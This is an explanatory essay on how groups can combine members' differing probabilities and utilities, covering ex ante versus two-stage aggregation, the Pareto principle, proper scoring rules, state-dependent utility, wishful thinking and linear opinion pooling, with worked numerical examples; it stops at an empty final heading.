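# Aggregating beliefs and aggregating values: how to combine the judgments of people who disagree about both

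## Disagreements about facts, disagreements about values, and two ways to combine them

Aggregating beliefs and values means turning the judgments of several people into one basis for a group's decision. Members of a group, such as a company board, an expert panel or a family, can disagree in their beliefs about what will happen or their values about what would be good. For example, a town council may split over a flood barrier because some members expect no flood, or because some would hate to lose the view of the river, and observers cannot tell which from a show of hands.

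For decades welfare economists mostly ignored beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the field's classic theorems involve no uncertainty, because everyone in them knows and agrees on what the options are. The economist John Harsanyi introduced uncertainty in two papers in 1953 and 1955, but the people in his theory all use the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, found this too restrictive, since much disagreement is about means. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree about how to achieve them.

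### One person's choice

The basic concepts are easiest to see with a single person. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Her two possible acts are going and staying. An act is an option whose outcome depends on the state of the world, and here the two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. Each combination of act and state has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number representing how much she values it.

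| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 | 20 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 |

Her credence that the boat is seaworthy, meaning the probability she assigns to it, is 0.5. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by her credences in the states that lead to them:

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here p(s) is her credence in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of act a in that state. Going scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and staying scores 100, so she should go. The layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory separates belief from desire. In his theory, people desire outcomes and have beliefs about states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains.

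Her partner might accept every utility in the table but have a credence of only 0.4 that the boat is seaworthy. For him, going scores 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92, so he would rather stay. A different partner might share her credence of 0.5 but value life on an undamaged boat at only 150. For him, going scores 85, so he would also rather stay. A good report from a surveyor could change the first man's mind. It would change the second man's mind only if it raised his credence well above 0.5.

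A person's utilities represent how they rank gambles, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's scale. But two people could both have that preference even if one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it less than the other two cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that utilities do not permit comparisons between people without further assumptions. Adding one person's utilities to another's requires such an assumption, and the examples below make it.

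### The Pareto principle and two methods of aggregation

Under the Pareto principle, the most familiar requirement on group preferences, a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, separates a weak version, which covers only cases where everyone has a strict preference, from a strong one. The strong version also requires the group to be indifferent when all its members are, and to prefer an option when at least one member strictly prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. He also warns against confusing preference with welfare. The principle concerns what people prefer, and a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him on the whole.

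A group facing uncertainty can ask its members which act they prefer now, before the uncertainty is resolved (ex ante), or how they would rank the outcomes once the true state was known (ex post). Each approach has its own method of aggregation.

In two-stage aggregation, the ex post method, the group first combines everyone's credences into group probabilities P(s), using some pooling rule. Separately, it combines everyone's utilities into a group utility. Then it behaves like a single person and chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

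V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · [Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a, s)]

The weights wᵢ, which sum to one, fix how much each person i counts. Ex ante aggregation never forms a group probability. Each person works out the expected utility of the act with his or her own credences, and the group adds up the results:

W(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(a, s)]

The two formulas look alike and often give the same result. If everyone has the same credences, and the pooling rule leaves those credences unchanged, the two methods add the same terms in a different order. They also agree if everyone has the same utilities and the group pools credences by a weighted average with the same weights. The methods give different results only when people disagree about both facts and values. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), theorems by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin show that,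 in this case, a group with its own credences and utilities can satisfy the Pareto principle only by making one member a dictator.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues illustrated the conflict with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85 percent sure he will win.

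| | If the first man wins | If the second man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | credence 0.85, utility 1 | credence 0.15, utility −5 | 0.10 |
| Second man | credence 0.15, utility −5 | credence 0.85, utility 1 | 0.10 |
| Group, by averaging | probability 0.5, utility −2 | probability 0.5, utility −2 | −2 |

Each man calculates the expected utility of fighting as 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, which is greater than 0, so both prefer to fight. With these utilities, a man breaks even if his credence in winning is 5/6, or about 83 percent, only slightly below the 85 percent each man assigns himself. No single probability that the first man wins would make both prefer to fight, because the first man would need it to be above 5/6 and the second would need it to be below 1/6.

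Ex ante aggregation averages the two scores of 0.10 and favours the duel. The two-stage method favours going home. One man dies whoever wins, and with equal weights the group's utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 in either case. The duel therefore scores −2 against 0 for going home, whatever the pooled credences are. The pooled credences do matter in the version in Dietrich (2021), *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, where the second man is reckless and assigns losing a utility of 0. Group utility is then 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, so the group should fight only if its pooled probability that the first man wins is above 0.8.

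The ex ante and two-stage methods give different scores in the original duel because each man has most confidence in the state he would most like to be true. With equal weights and averaged credences, the ex ante score exceeds the two-stage score by the covariance, across people, between credence in a state and utility in that state, summed over the states. In the duel this covariance is 1.05 for each state, or 2.10 in total, which is the difference between the two-stage score of −2 and the ex ante score of 0.10. Pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose two players can enter a contest worth 5 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and each is 85 percent sure of losing. Both decline, because each expects −0.10 from entering, yet the two-stage method gives the contest a score of 2 and recommends that they enter.

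The two-stage method can therefore break the Pareto principle in either direction, which needs justifying. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, because they agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues do not go as far as saying that the duel should not take place. Howard Raiffa went further in 1968. He described a panel of experts who all prefer one option although their average credences and average utilities favour another, and he thought the group should go by the averages. Someone who prefers the ex ante method can answer that the two men are adults who have considered the stakes and made up their minds, and that the score of −2 reflects neither man's opinion.

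### Whether a belief can be wrong when a taste cannot

The usual argument for overruling the duellists relies on a difference between beliefs and tastes. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) illustrates the difference with two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap so that she has both apples and he has both bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year's time is 2/3, Bill thinks it is 1/3, and they bet their dollars on it. The two trades are mathematically identical, and in both, each party prefers trading to not trading.

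An onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of preferring apples. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, and if they agreed on a probability, they could not both expect to gain. The difference is clearer in extreme cases. If Alice has no use for bananas and Bob none for apples, the swap makes perfect sense, whereas if Ann is certain that the price will be high and Bill is certain that it will not, one of them will turn out in a year to have been wrong. The same paper quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that people can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities but not about what their tastes should be. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, imagine a man who pays 100 dollars for a ring. His reason for buying it is open to discussion if he thinks the ring will show him the future, but not if he finds it beautiful.

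Mongin and Pivato use this to object to the ex ante Pareto principle. Respecting every shared preference between acts means deferring to people on facts as well as on values, and an observer with evidence may legitimately dispute the facts.

The contrast depends on what one takes a probability to be. Savage derived credences and utilities together from a person's preferences, and some theorists regard both as mere terms in the formula, with no meaning outside it. On that view, a difference in credence is no more a sign of error than a difference in taste. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this position is coherent but think it fits practice poorly, because economists expect new information to change probabilities but not utilities, and people call beliefs unreasonable far more readily than utilities.

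Doubts also come from the side of values. Thoma notes that some philosophers think certain ends are irrational in themselves. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, allows that a person can have authority in matters of value, through taste or a special capacity for judgment, which gives others grounds to revise their own valuations. This is not a fringe opinion. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Even on aesthetic value, where one might expect subjectivism to have the most support, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 43.5 percent accepting or leaning towards the view that it is objective, and 40.6 percent towards the view that it is subjective. This does not affect the example of Alice and her apples, because the merit of a painting is different from somebody's fondness for it. But groups more often have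 to decide about things like the worth of a landscape or a fair division of costs, and anyone who thinks that people can be mistaken about those has less reason to treat disagreements about facts and values differently.

### What the group's opinion is for

If beliefs can be mistaken, a group may want its pooled probability to be as close to the truth as possible. It may instead want the probability to represent its members fairly. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call the first aim epistemic and the second procedural. A group needs different weights for each aim once some members know more than others. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* uses the example of three epidemiologists. Anya is 20 percent sure that polio will be gone by 2030, Bon is 60 percent sure and Carys 70 percent. Equal weights give 50 percent. If Anya has much the best record and accuracy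 is the aim, she might get a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, which gives 38 percent. A minister ordering vaccine would presumably want the second figure, but a professional body reporting its members' views would have trouble defending anything but the first. Fairness is the more natural aim for utilities, at least for those who think there is no true value for a group to approach.

Dietrich and List also ask whether the pooled opinion is a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, members use the pooled opinion when they act for the group and otherwise keep their own. In a consensus, they adopt the pooled opinion as their own. Aggregation by itself yields only a compromise. As Bradley puts it, people consent to the result because they endorse the method that produced it, without changing their private opinions. Changing those requires inquiry or discussion.

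If the duellists accept 0.5 as a compromise, each still privately expects to win and wants to fight, so the group has overruled them both. If they reached 0.5 as a consensus, each would calculate the duel's expected value as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and both methods would imply that they should not fight.

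## Finding out what each person believes and what each person values

Two-stage aggregation needs each member's credences and utilities as separate inputs. The simplest way to get them is to ask, but people may answer carelessly or distort their answers to influence the group. Economists therefore usually pay for accurate answers or infer beliefs and values from choices.

### Paying for honest credences

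A scoring rule pays a forecaster an amount that depends on the probability they reported and on what then happens. It is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting their actual credences. The most obvious rule pays q euros if it rains and 1 − q euros if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability of rain. This rule is not proper, because someone whose credence is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 euros from an honest report, but 0.70 euros from claiming to be certain of rain.

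The quadratic score fixes this by penalising the square of the error. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. For someone with credence p, the expected score is

S(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

The derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). It is positive when the report is below p and negative when it is above, so the best report is exactly p. Rearranging gives S(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)², so a false report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from p. With a credence of 0.7, the expected score is now 0.79 for an honest report and 0.70 for a report of 1. Small misreports lower the score very little, though, and reporting 0.75 loses only 0.0025.

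The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move the report towards 0.5 to bring the two possible payments closer together. If their utility is the square root of the payment, for example, they will report about 0.65 when their credence is 0.7. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, avoided this problem in one experiment with a method called matching probabilities. A participant states a probability x that an answer is right, and a computer draws a random number z. If z is larger than x, the participant gets a lottery ticket that wins a prize with probability z. Otherwise the participant wins the prize if the answer is right. When z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is ½(1 + 2px − x²), which is also highest at x = p. Because there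 is only one prize, participants do best by maximising their chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Utilities from lotteries with stated odds

No later event can show that a reported utility was wrong, so utilities can't be scored, and an interviewer has to rely on choices. As in the example of the holiday in Bangkok, the interviewer gives the best outcome on a list a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, the interviewer adjusts the odds of a lottery over the best and worst until the person is indifferent between the lottery and that outcome. The interviewer must state the odds, because if the lottery depended on next winter's rainfall, for example, the person's answer would also reflect their credences about rain.

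The resulting utilities depend on which outcomes are listed. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, imagines two patients with different diseases, A and B. Each cares only about treatment for their own disease, and values no treatment at 0, a good treatment at ½ and an excellent one at 1. A good treatment for A alone then has the same total utility as a good treatment for B alone. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome and its utility rises to 1. The total now favours treating B, although neither patient has changed their mind.

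### Savage's method

Savage's theory derives both credences and utilities from choices between acts, without any stated odds. Someone who would rather win 100 euros if it rains than win 100 euros if a certain candidate is elected presumably thinks rain more likely. If states can be divided finely enough, enough of these comparisons rank events by likelihood in a way that fixes a numerical probability for each. Acts then work as lotteries with known odds, and utilities follow as before. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his postulates, they can be represented by exactly one set of credences combined with a utility function that is the same in every state. The utilities are also fixed, apart from their zero and unit. Dietrich uses Anscombe and Aumann's later variant, in which an act leads to a lottery with stated odds in each state.

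Inferring beliefs from bets relies on two of the postulates. People must rank outcomes the same way in every state they consider possible, and which event they prefer to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines both through the case of Mr Smith, which Aumann described in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out what it is.

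Suppose his credence that she will survive is 0.5, and that he would become more cautious with money if she died. An amount x has a utility of x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on a particular form of recovery, to which he gives a credence of 0.1. If the prize is 100, the bet on recovery has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on death 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is 9, the bet on recovery has an expected utility of 0.9 and the bet on death 1.5. His choices at the two prizes imply opposite rankings of which event is more likely, so the theorist can at least see that something is wrong.

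Other reactions to her death would not be detectable in this way. If Mr Smith would get half as much value from each euro if she died, his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the method gives his credence in her survival as 2/3. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method represents him as certain that she will live. Baccelli's other example is a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would not care about money afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so a client who relied on her bets would be badly misled.

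### The identification problem

These are cases of state-dependent utility, where an outcome's value depends on the state in which it occurs. They create an identification problem, because a person's choices reveal only the product of credence and utility in each state. Suppose a woman can win a prize in state 1 or state 2, and winning nothing has utility 0 in both. All three rows of the table fit the same choices.

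| Credences in states 1 and 2 | Utility of the prize in states 1 and 2 | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.25 and 2.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

Savage's method always selects the last row, where the prize is worth the same in both states. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. If we replace the credences p(s) with any others, q(s), that are above zero in every state, and multiply each utility by p(s)/q(s), every act keeps its expected utility. We therefore cannot use a person's choices to distinguish the two versions.

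Scoring rules have the same weakness. If a forecaster has credence p in an event, and each unit of the payment is worth a to her when the event happens and b when it does not, her best report under the quadratic score is pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]. Matching probabilities gives the same formula. The woman's best report for state 1 is 2/3 with the numbers in either the first or the second row, so someone with a credence of 0.5 and someone with a credence of 0.8 would both report 2/3, which neither believes.

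The difference can change what a group decides. Suppose the woman has a colleague with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 who values the prize at 1 in either state, and the two must choose between a prize for both of them in state 1 and a prize for both in state 2. They use the two-stage method, averaging their credences and their utilities with equal weights. If the first row is true of her, the pooled credences are 0.45 and 0.55, the group utilities are 1.5 and 1, and they choose the prize in state 1, by 0.675 to 0.55. If the second row is true, the pooled credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the group utilities are 1.125 and 1.75, and they choose the prize in state 2, by 0.70 to 0.675. Ex ante aggregation uses only the product of each person's credence and utility in each state, so it favours state 1 by 0.70 to 0.55 in both cases. Any overall verdict has the same ambiguity, including an expert's recommendation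 or a human rating used to train an AI system.

### Assuming the problem away, or asking for more

Most theorists assume that utility is state-independent. This is reasonable for a small bet on the weather in a distant city, but groups mostly deliberate about states that matter to them, such as floods, wars and epidemics. Savage's answer was to describe outcomes more fully, so that Mr Smith receives "50 dollars and the operation has failed" rather than just 50 dollars. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even in states where it fails.

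The alternative is to collect more data. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, add preferences between lotteries whose prizes are combinations of an outcome and a state. Their example is a football fan deciding whether to go to the stadium or watch on television. He can compare sitting in the stadium with watching at home when both come with a 15 percent chance of rain and an 85 percent chance of good weather. Because these odds are stipulated, his own credence plays no role, and his answers show how much each outcome is worth to him in each state. His ordinary choices reveal the products of these values and his credences, so dividing by the values gives the credences.

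If the answers of the woman in the table show that the prize is worth twice as much to her in state 1 as in state 2, dividing 1 and 0.5 by 2 and 1 gives credences of 0.5 and 0.5. If it is worth half as much in state 1, dividing by 1 and 2 gives 1 and 0.25, which rescale to credences of 0.8 and 0.2.

The method requires Mr Smith to compare 100 dollars with his wife certainly alive to nothing with his wife certainly dead, a choice nobody could ever offer him. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such choices are hard to imagine, but they think the comparisons make sense. They point out that a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land is choosing between different odds of staying alive. Baccelli (2017) concludes that any full solution has to go beyond actual choices when people cannot influence the events in question. In 2019 he qualified this for people who do not maximise expected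 utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise finds that choices often do identify beliefs and utilities outside that theory, but this is little help to a group whose procedure assumes expected utility.

In practice, the easiest extra data to get are people's own statements of what they believe. Karni has defended using them, and the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks true probabilities can come only from such reports. A council can ask its members how likely they think a flood is and, separately, how bad it would be.

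### Working with preferences alone

Like the theorists who treat credences as mere terms in a formula, Sprumont regards a probability in Savage's theory as "just an abstract system of weights", which may reflect both how likely the person thinks an event is and other things. He therefore keeps the Pareto principle and instead gives up the requirement that the group itself behave like a Savage agent.

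In the simplest version of his rule, the group measures each person's expected utility from the worst outcome on that person's list and ranks acts by the product of these numbers. In the example of the two diseases, the rule ranks the two good treatments equally whether or not an excellent treatment for B is possible, because doubling one patient's utilities doubles the product for every act. Other versions give people different weights, which may depend on everyone's beliefs.

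Sprumont accepts that people really disagree about likelihoods, and that the Pareto principle is problematic when they do. He objects to weakening the principle without a model that separates judgments of likelihood from everything else in a person's probabilities. But a group that follows him cannot correct a member's factual error until that member's own preferences change.

### Wishes inside stated beliefs

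Asking people directly for their credences works only if their wishes don't influence their beliefs. Engelmann and colleagues tested for this influence in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory judged whether a briefly flashed pattern tilted left or right. One direction, which the experimenters varied, carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. The participants' answers could not affect the shock, so they had every reason to answer accurately. They correctly identified 72.3 percent of the harmless patterns but only 68.6 percent of the threatening ones.

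Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap was about 17 percentage points in one with 221 people and 4 points in one with 426 people, who had to combine a sequence of patterns. It was 8 points in one with 407 people, who judged whether there were more red or blue dots. Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 percent for harmless patterns and 69.8 percent for threatening ones.

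In the first three experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 did not reduce the gap. It narrowed only in the dot task, where people could take their time and count, and only among those who made more effort and became more accurate. Participants in the first experiment also rated their confidence under the matching-probabilities method, and these ratings showed a similar bias. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting the belief they have, so it cannot remove the bias if a wish has already shaped that belief.

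There is also no simple way to correct people's stated beliefs for wishful thinking. In the researchers' model, self-deception should increase with the severity of the threat and decrease with the reward for accuracy. But raising the possible loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds made people more anxious without significantly increasing the bias.

The wider evidence is mixed. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, again found wishful thinking about losses, but found pessimism about gains. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which found wishful thinking when people predicted outcomes but not when they stated their confidence or a probability. The size of the effect varied too much between tasks for anyone to use it to correct a real committee's forecasts.

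Members of a group who dread different outcomes will tend to err in different directions, so averaging will cancel some of the error. But if all the councillors dread a flood, they may all underestimate its probability, and averaging their credences won't expose the error. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest, so a council that suspects wishful thinking is more likely to reduce it by commissioning a clearer flood survey than by offering its members a larger bonus for accuracy.

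## Averaging probabilities

The simplest way to combine the credences of a group's members is to average them. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of three climate experts who assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the world warming by more than one degree Celsius in the next 20 years. With equal weights, the panel's probability is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5. The panel could also give some experts more weight than others, as in the example of the three epidemiologists.

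This kind of pooling rule is a linear pool. It gives each person i a weight wᵢ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one, and it uses the same weights for every event A:

P(A) = w₁p₁(A) + w₂p₂(A) + … + wₙpₙ(A)

At one extreme everyone has the same weight, and at the other one person has all of it and is in effect a dictator.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, defend a method in which the members set the weights themselves by rating one another. Suppose one expert has a credence of 0.3 and another has a credence of 0.7. The first gives his own opinion a weight of 0.6 and hers 0.4, while the second gives her own 0.7 and his 0.3. If each adopts the average calculated with their own weights, their credences become 0.46 and 0.58. A second round gives 0.508 and 0.544, and further rounds bring both to about 0.529. The result is a linear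 pool of their original credences, with weights of 3/7 for the first expert and 4/7 for the second.

### The event-by-event requirement

Averaging is only one way to combine numbers, so a group needs some reason to choose it. One approach is to decide what a good pooling rule must do and then find out which rules do it. Two requirements seem modest. The first is that if all members have the same credences about everything, the group should adopt them. The second is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' credences in that event. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, the group's probability that a coin lands heads should not depend on what its members think about this year's global temperature.

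János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both requirements when there are more than two possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could turn out. This is surprising, because the event-by-event requirement seems to allow a different formula for every event. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, distinguish the idea that an event's pooled probability depends only on people's credences in that event from the idea that the same formula applies to every event. The theorem shows that a group that accepts the first idea and respects unanimity must also accept the second.

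The proof uses little more than school algebra. Suppose Ada and Ben sit on a town council and are considering three outcomes for next winter, exactly one of which will happen.

| | River stays within its banks | River floods only the meadows | River reaches the houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Let f, g and h be the council's formulas for the three outcomes, in the order of the table. Each turns Ada's and Ben's credences in one outcome into a probability for the council. The council's probabilities must sum to one:

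f(0.5, 0.2) + g(0.3, 0.3) + h(0.2, 0.5) = 1

Now suppose Ada and Ben both decide that the river is certain to leave its banks, and both move the credence they had in the first outcome to the meadows. Their credences about the houses stay the same, so

f(0, 0) + g(0.8, 0.5) + h(0.2, 0.5) = 1

The term f(0, 0) must be zero. If Ada and Ben agreed about everything and gave the first outcome no chance, unanimity would oblige the council to give it no chance either, and under the event-by-event requirement their disagreement about the other outcomes cannot change that. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

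g(0.8, 0.5) = f(0.5, 0.2) + g(0.3, 0.3)

The same steps work for any other credences. If x and y are each a pair of credences, one from Ada and one from Ben, then g(x + y) = f(x) + g(y). Setting both credences in y to zero gives g(x) = f(x), so the council must use the same formula for both outcomes, and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Repeating the argument with other outcomes shows that the council must use this formula for all of them.

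The council can therefore calculate Ada's and Ben's contributions separately, since f(0.5, 0.2) = f(0.5, 0) + f(0, 0.2). Two contributions of f(0.5, 0) add up to f(1, 0), so each is half of it. Similarly, f(0.1, 0) is a tenth of f(1, 0), and f(0.3, 0) is three tenths. For any credence that is a fraction, Ada's contribution is her credence multiplied by f(1, 0). The same holds for all other credences, because a higher credence never lowers the result, so each remaining value lies between the values for nearby fractions. Ada's weight is therefore f(1, 0), and Ben's is f(0, 1). The weights sum to one because the council must be certain of an outcome when both Ada and Ben are. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner 2014) gives the full proof for any number of people.

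The theorem fails when there are only two possible worlds. If the only question is whether it will rain, a group of three can use the median credence instead of the average. The median satisfies unanimity, and the medians for rain and no rain always sum to one. With three outcomes, the medians may not sum to one. If a third councillor with credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 joins Ada and Ben, the medians are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7.

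Unanimity is also essential. Wagner describes the rules that become possible without it, including some that give a person negative weight. For example, with three outcomes, a council could set the probability of each by subtracting Ada's credence in it from one and halving the result. Her credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. These are coherent probabilities, and each depends only on her credence in that outcome, but they rank the outcomes in the opposite order to hers.

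### Experts on different questions

Most groups would like to listen to different people on different questions. Suppose Ada is the better judge of dry winters and Ben is the better judge of severe floods. The council might take the probability that the river stays within its banks from Ada, the probability that the water reaches the houses from Ben, and the probability of the middle outcome, on which they agree, from either. These add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, so they are not probabilities. A council that acted on them would pay up to 1.30 euros for a set of three tickets, one for each outcome, although exactly one ticket will pay out, and it will pay 1 euro.

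Smaller differences in weight have the same effect. If Ada has a weight of 0.6 on the first outcome, 0.5 on the second and 0.4 on the third, and Ben has the rest, the council's numbers are 0.38, 0.30 and 0.38, which sum to 1.06. The council could divide Ada's and Ben's expert figures by their total of 1.3 to make them sum to one, but its probability for the meadows would then be 0.23, although both councillors think it is 0.3. That probability would also depend on what they think about the other two outcomes. With equal weights throughout, the averages are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which already sum to one.

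Rounding can cause a similar problem. If Ben's credences were 0.21, 0.31 and 0.48, the equal-weight averages would be 0.355, 0.305 and 0.34. Rounded to whole percentages, with halves rounded up, they sum to 101 percent. Wagner reports that he and Mark Shattuck proved that no rounding scheme can fix this. If both the members and the group must choose from a finite set of values, such as whole percentages, and there are at least three possible worlds, the only event-by-event rules either copy one member or announce an opinion fixed in advance. A group can avoid the problem by stating its probabilities to more decimal places than its members use.

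### Adding and removing questions

The practical case for averaging rests largely on the event-by-event requirement. The climate panel can settle its probability that greenhouse gas concentrations will pass some threshold, then turn to Arctic ice without reopening the earlier question. Members need to state credences only for events the group has reached. Dietrich and List also describe a democratic argument, that members' opinions on an issue should determine the collective opinion on that issue. They add that this is only one picture of democracy, since a group might reasonably let members' views on one issue affect its collective opinion on another.

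Averaging also prevents whoever writes the agenda from manipulating the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. McConway proved that this protection is equivalent to the event-by-event requirement, so a group that wants this protection and also wants to respect unanimity must average.

In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo's credences are 1/6 for heavy rain, 1/3 for light rain and 1/2 for no rain, while Stefan's are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The average probability of no rain is 0.5, whether or not heavy and light rain are treated as separate outcomes. Geometric pooling instead multiplies the two credences in each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to one. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, it also gives 0.5. With all three outcomes, the square roots are about 0.236, 0.236 and 0.5, which sum to about 0.971, and rescaling raises the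 probability of no rain to about 0.515. Someone who wanted a drier forecast could therefore get one by splitting rain into heavy and light, even though Rodrigo and Stefan agree on the chance of a dry day.

### Composite events

The event-by-event requirement is less attractive when an event combines unrelated things, as in Dietrich and List's example of "snow or wind". They see no reason why the group's probability for this event should depend only on people's credences in the combination, and not on their credences in snow and in wind.

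Suppose one forecaster gives snow a probability of 0.6 and rules out wind, while another gives wind 0.6 and rules out snow. Both have a credence of 0.6 in "snow or wind", so any linear pool gives 0.6. But if the first is an expert on snow and the second an expert on wind, the group has good reason to accept 0.6 for each event. If snow and wind are independent, the probability of at least one is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If instead the first is the wind expert and the second the snow expert, each has ruled out the event they know about, and the sensible answer is close to zero. The forecasters' credences in "snow or wind" are the same in both cases, so any event-by-event rule must give the same answer in both.

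One response is to leave such combinations off the agenda. The classic theorem assumes that a group assigns a probability to every event it can construct from its basic questions, which means 16 events for two logically unrelated questions and 65,536 for four. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2017) allows a group to choose its questions. The group can ask about a blizzard and about a rise in interest rates without asking about "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates", which may interest nobody and is hard to judge without knowing how the two are connected.

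The freedom this gives the group depends on how its questions are logically linked and how strictly it interprets unanimity. If the agenda is a set of three or more exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, the group still has to use a linear pool. But if the questions are logically unrelated, and the group only has to respect shared certainty about the events on its agenda, it can use different weights for different questions. For example, it can follow a meteorologist on blizzards and an economist on interest rates, because any probability of a blizzard is compatible with any probability of a rate rise.

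A stricter version of unanimity removes this freedom. Suppose the meteorologist is certain that there will be no blizzard and that rates will rise, while the economist is certain of the opposite on both points. A group that follows each expert on their own subject concludes that neither event will happen, although both experts are certain that one will. Under the stricter version, if the members' stated credences are consistent with all of them being certain of some event, the group's probabilities must also be consistent with certainty of that event, even if it is not on the agenda. Dietrich and List prove that, with three or more logically unrelated questions, only linear pools with the same weights for every event satisfy both this condition and the event-by-event requirement.

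They find the stricter version less compelling than the original, and the example supports them. Like the duellists, the two experts agree only because their opinions conflict, and each relies on an opinion outside their own field. So a group whose questions are unrelated has good reason to use specialist weights. Ada and Ben's council cannot use them because its three outcomes are mutually exclusive.

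### The reasons behind a credence

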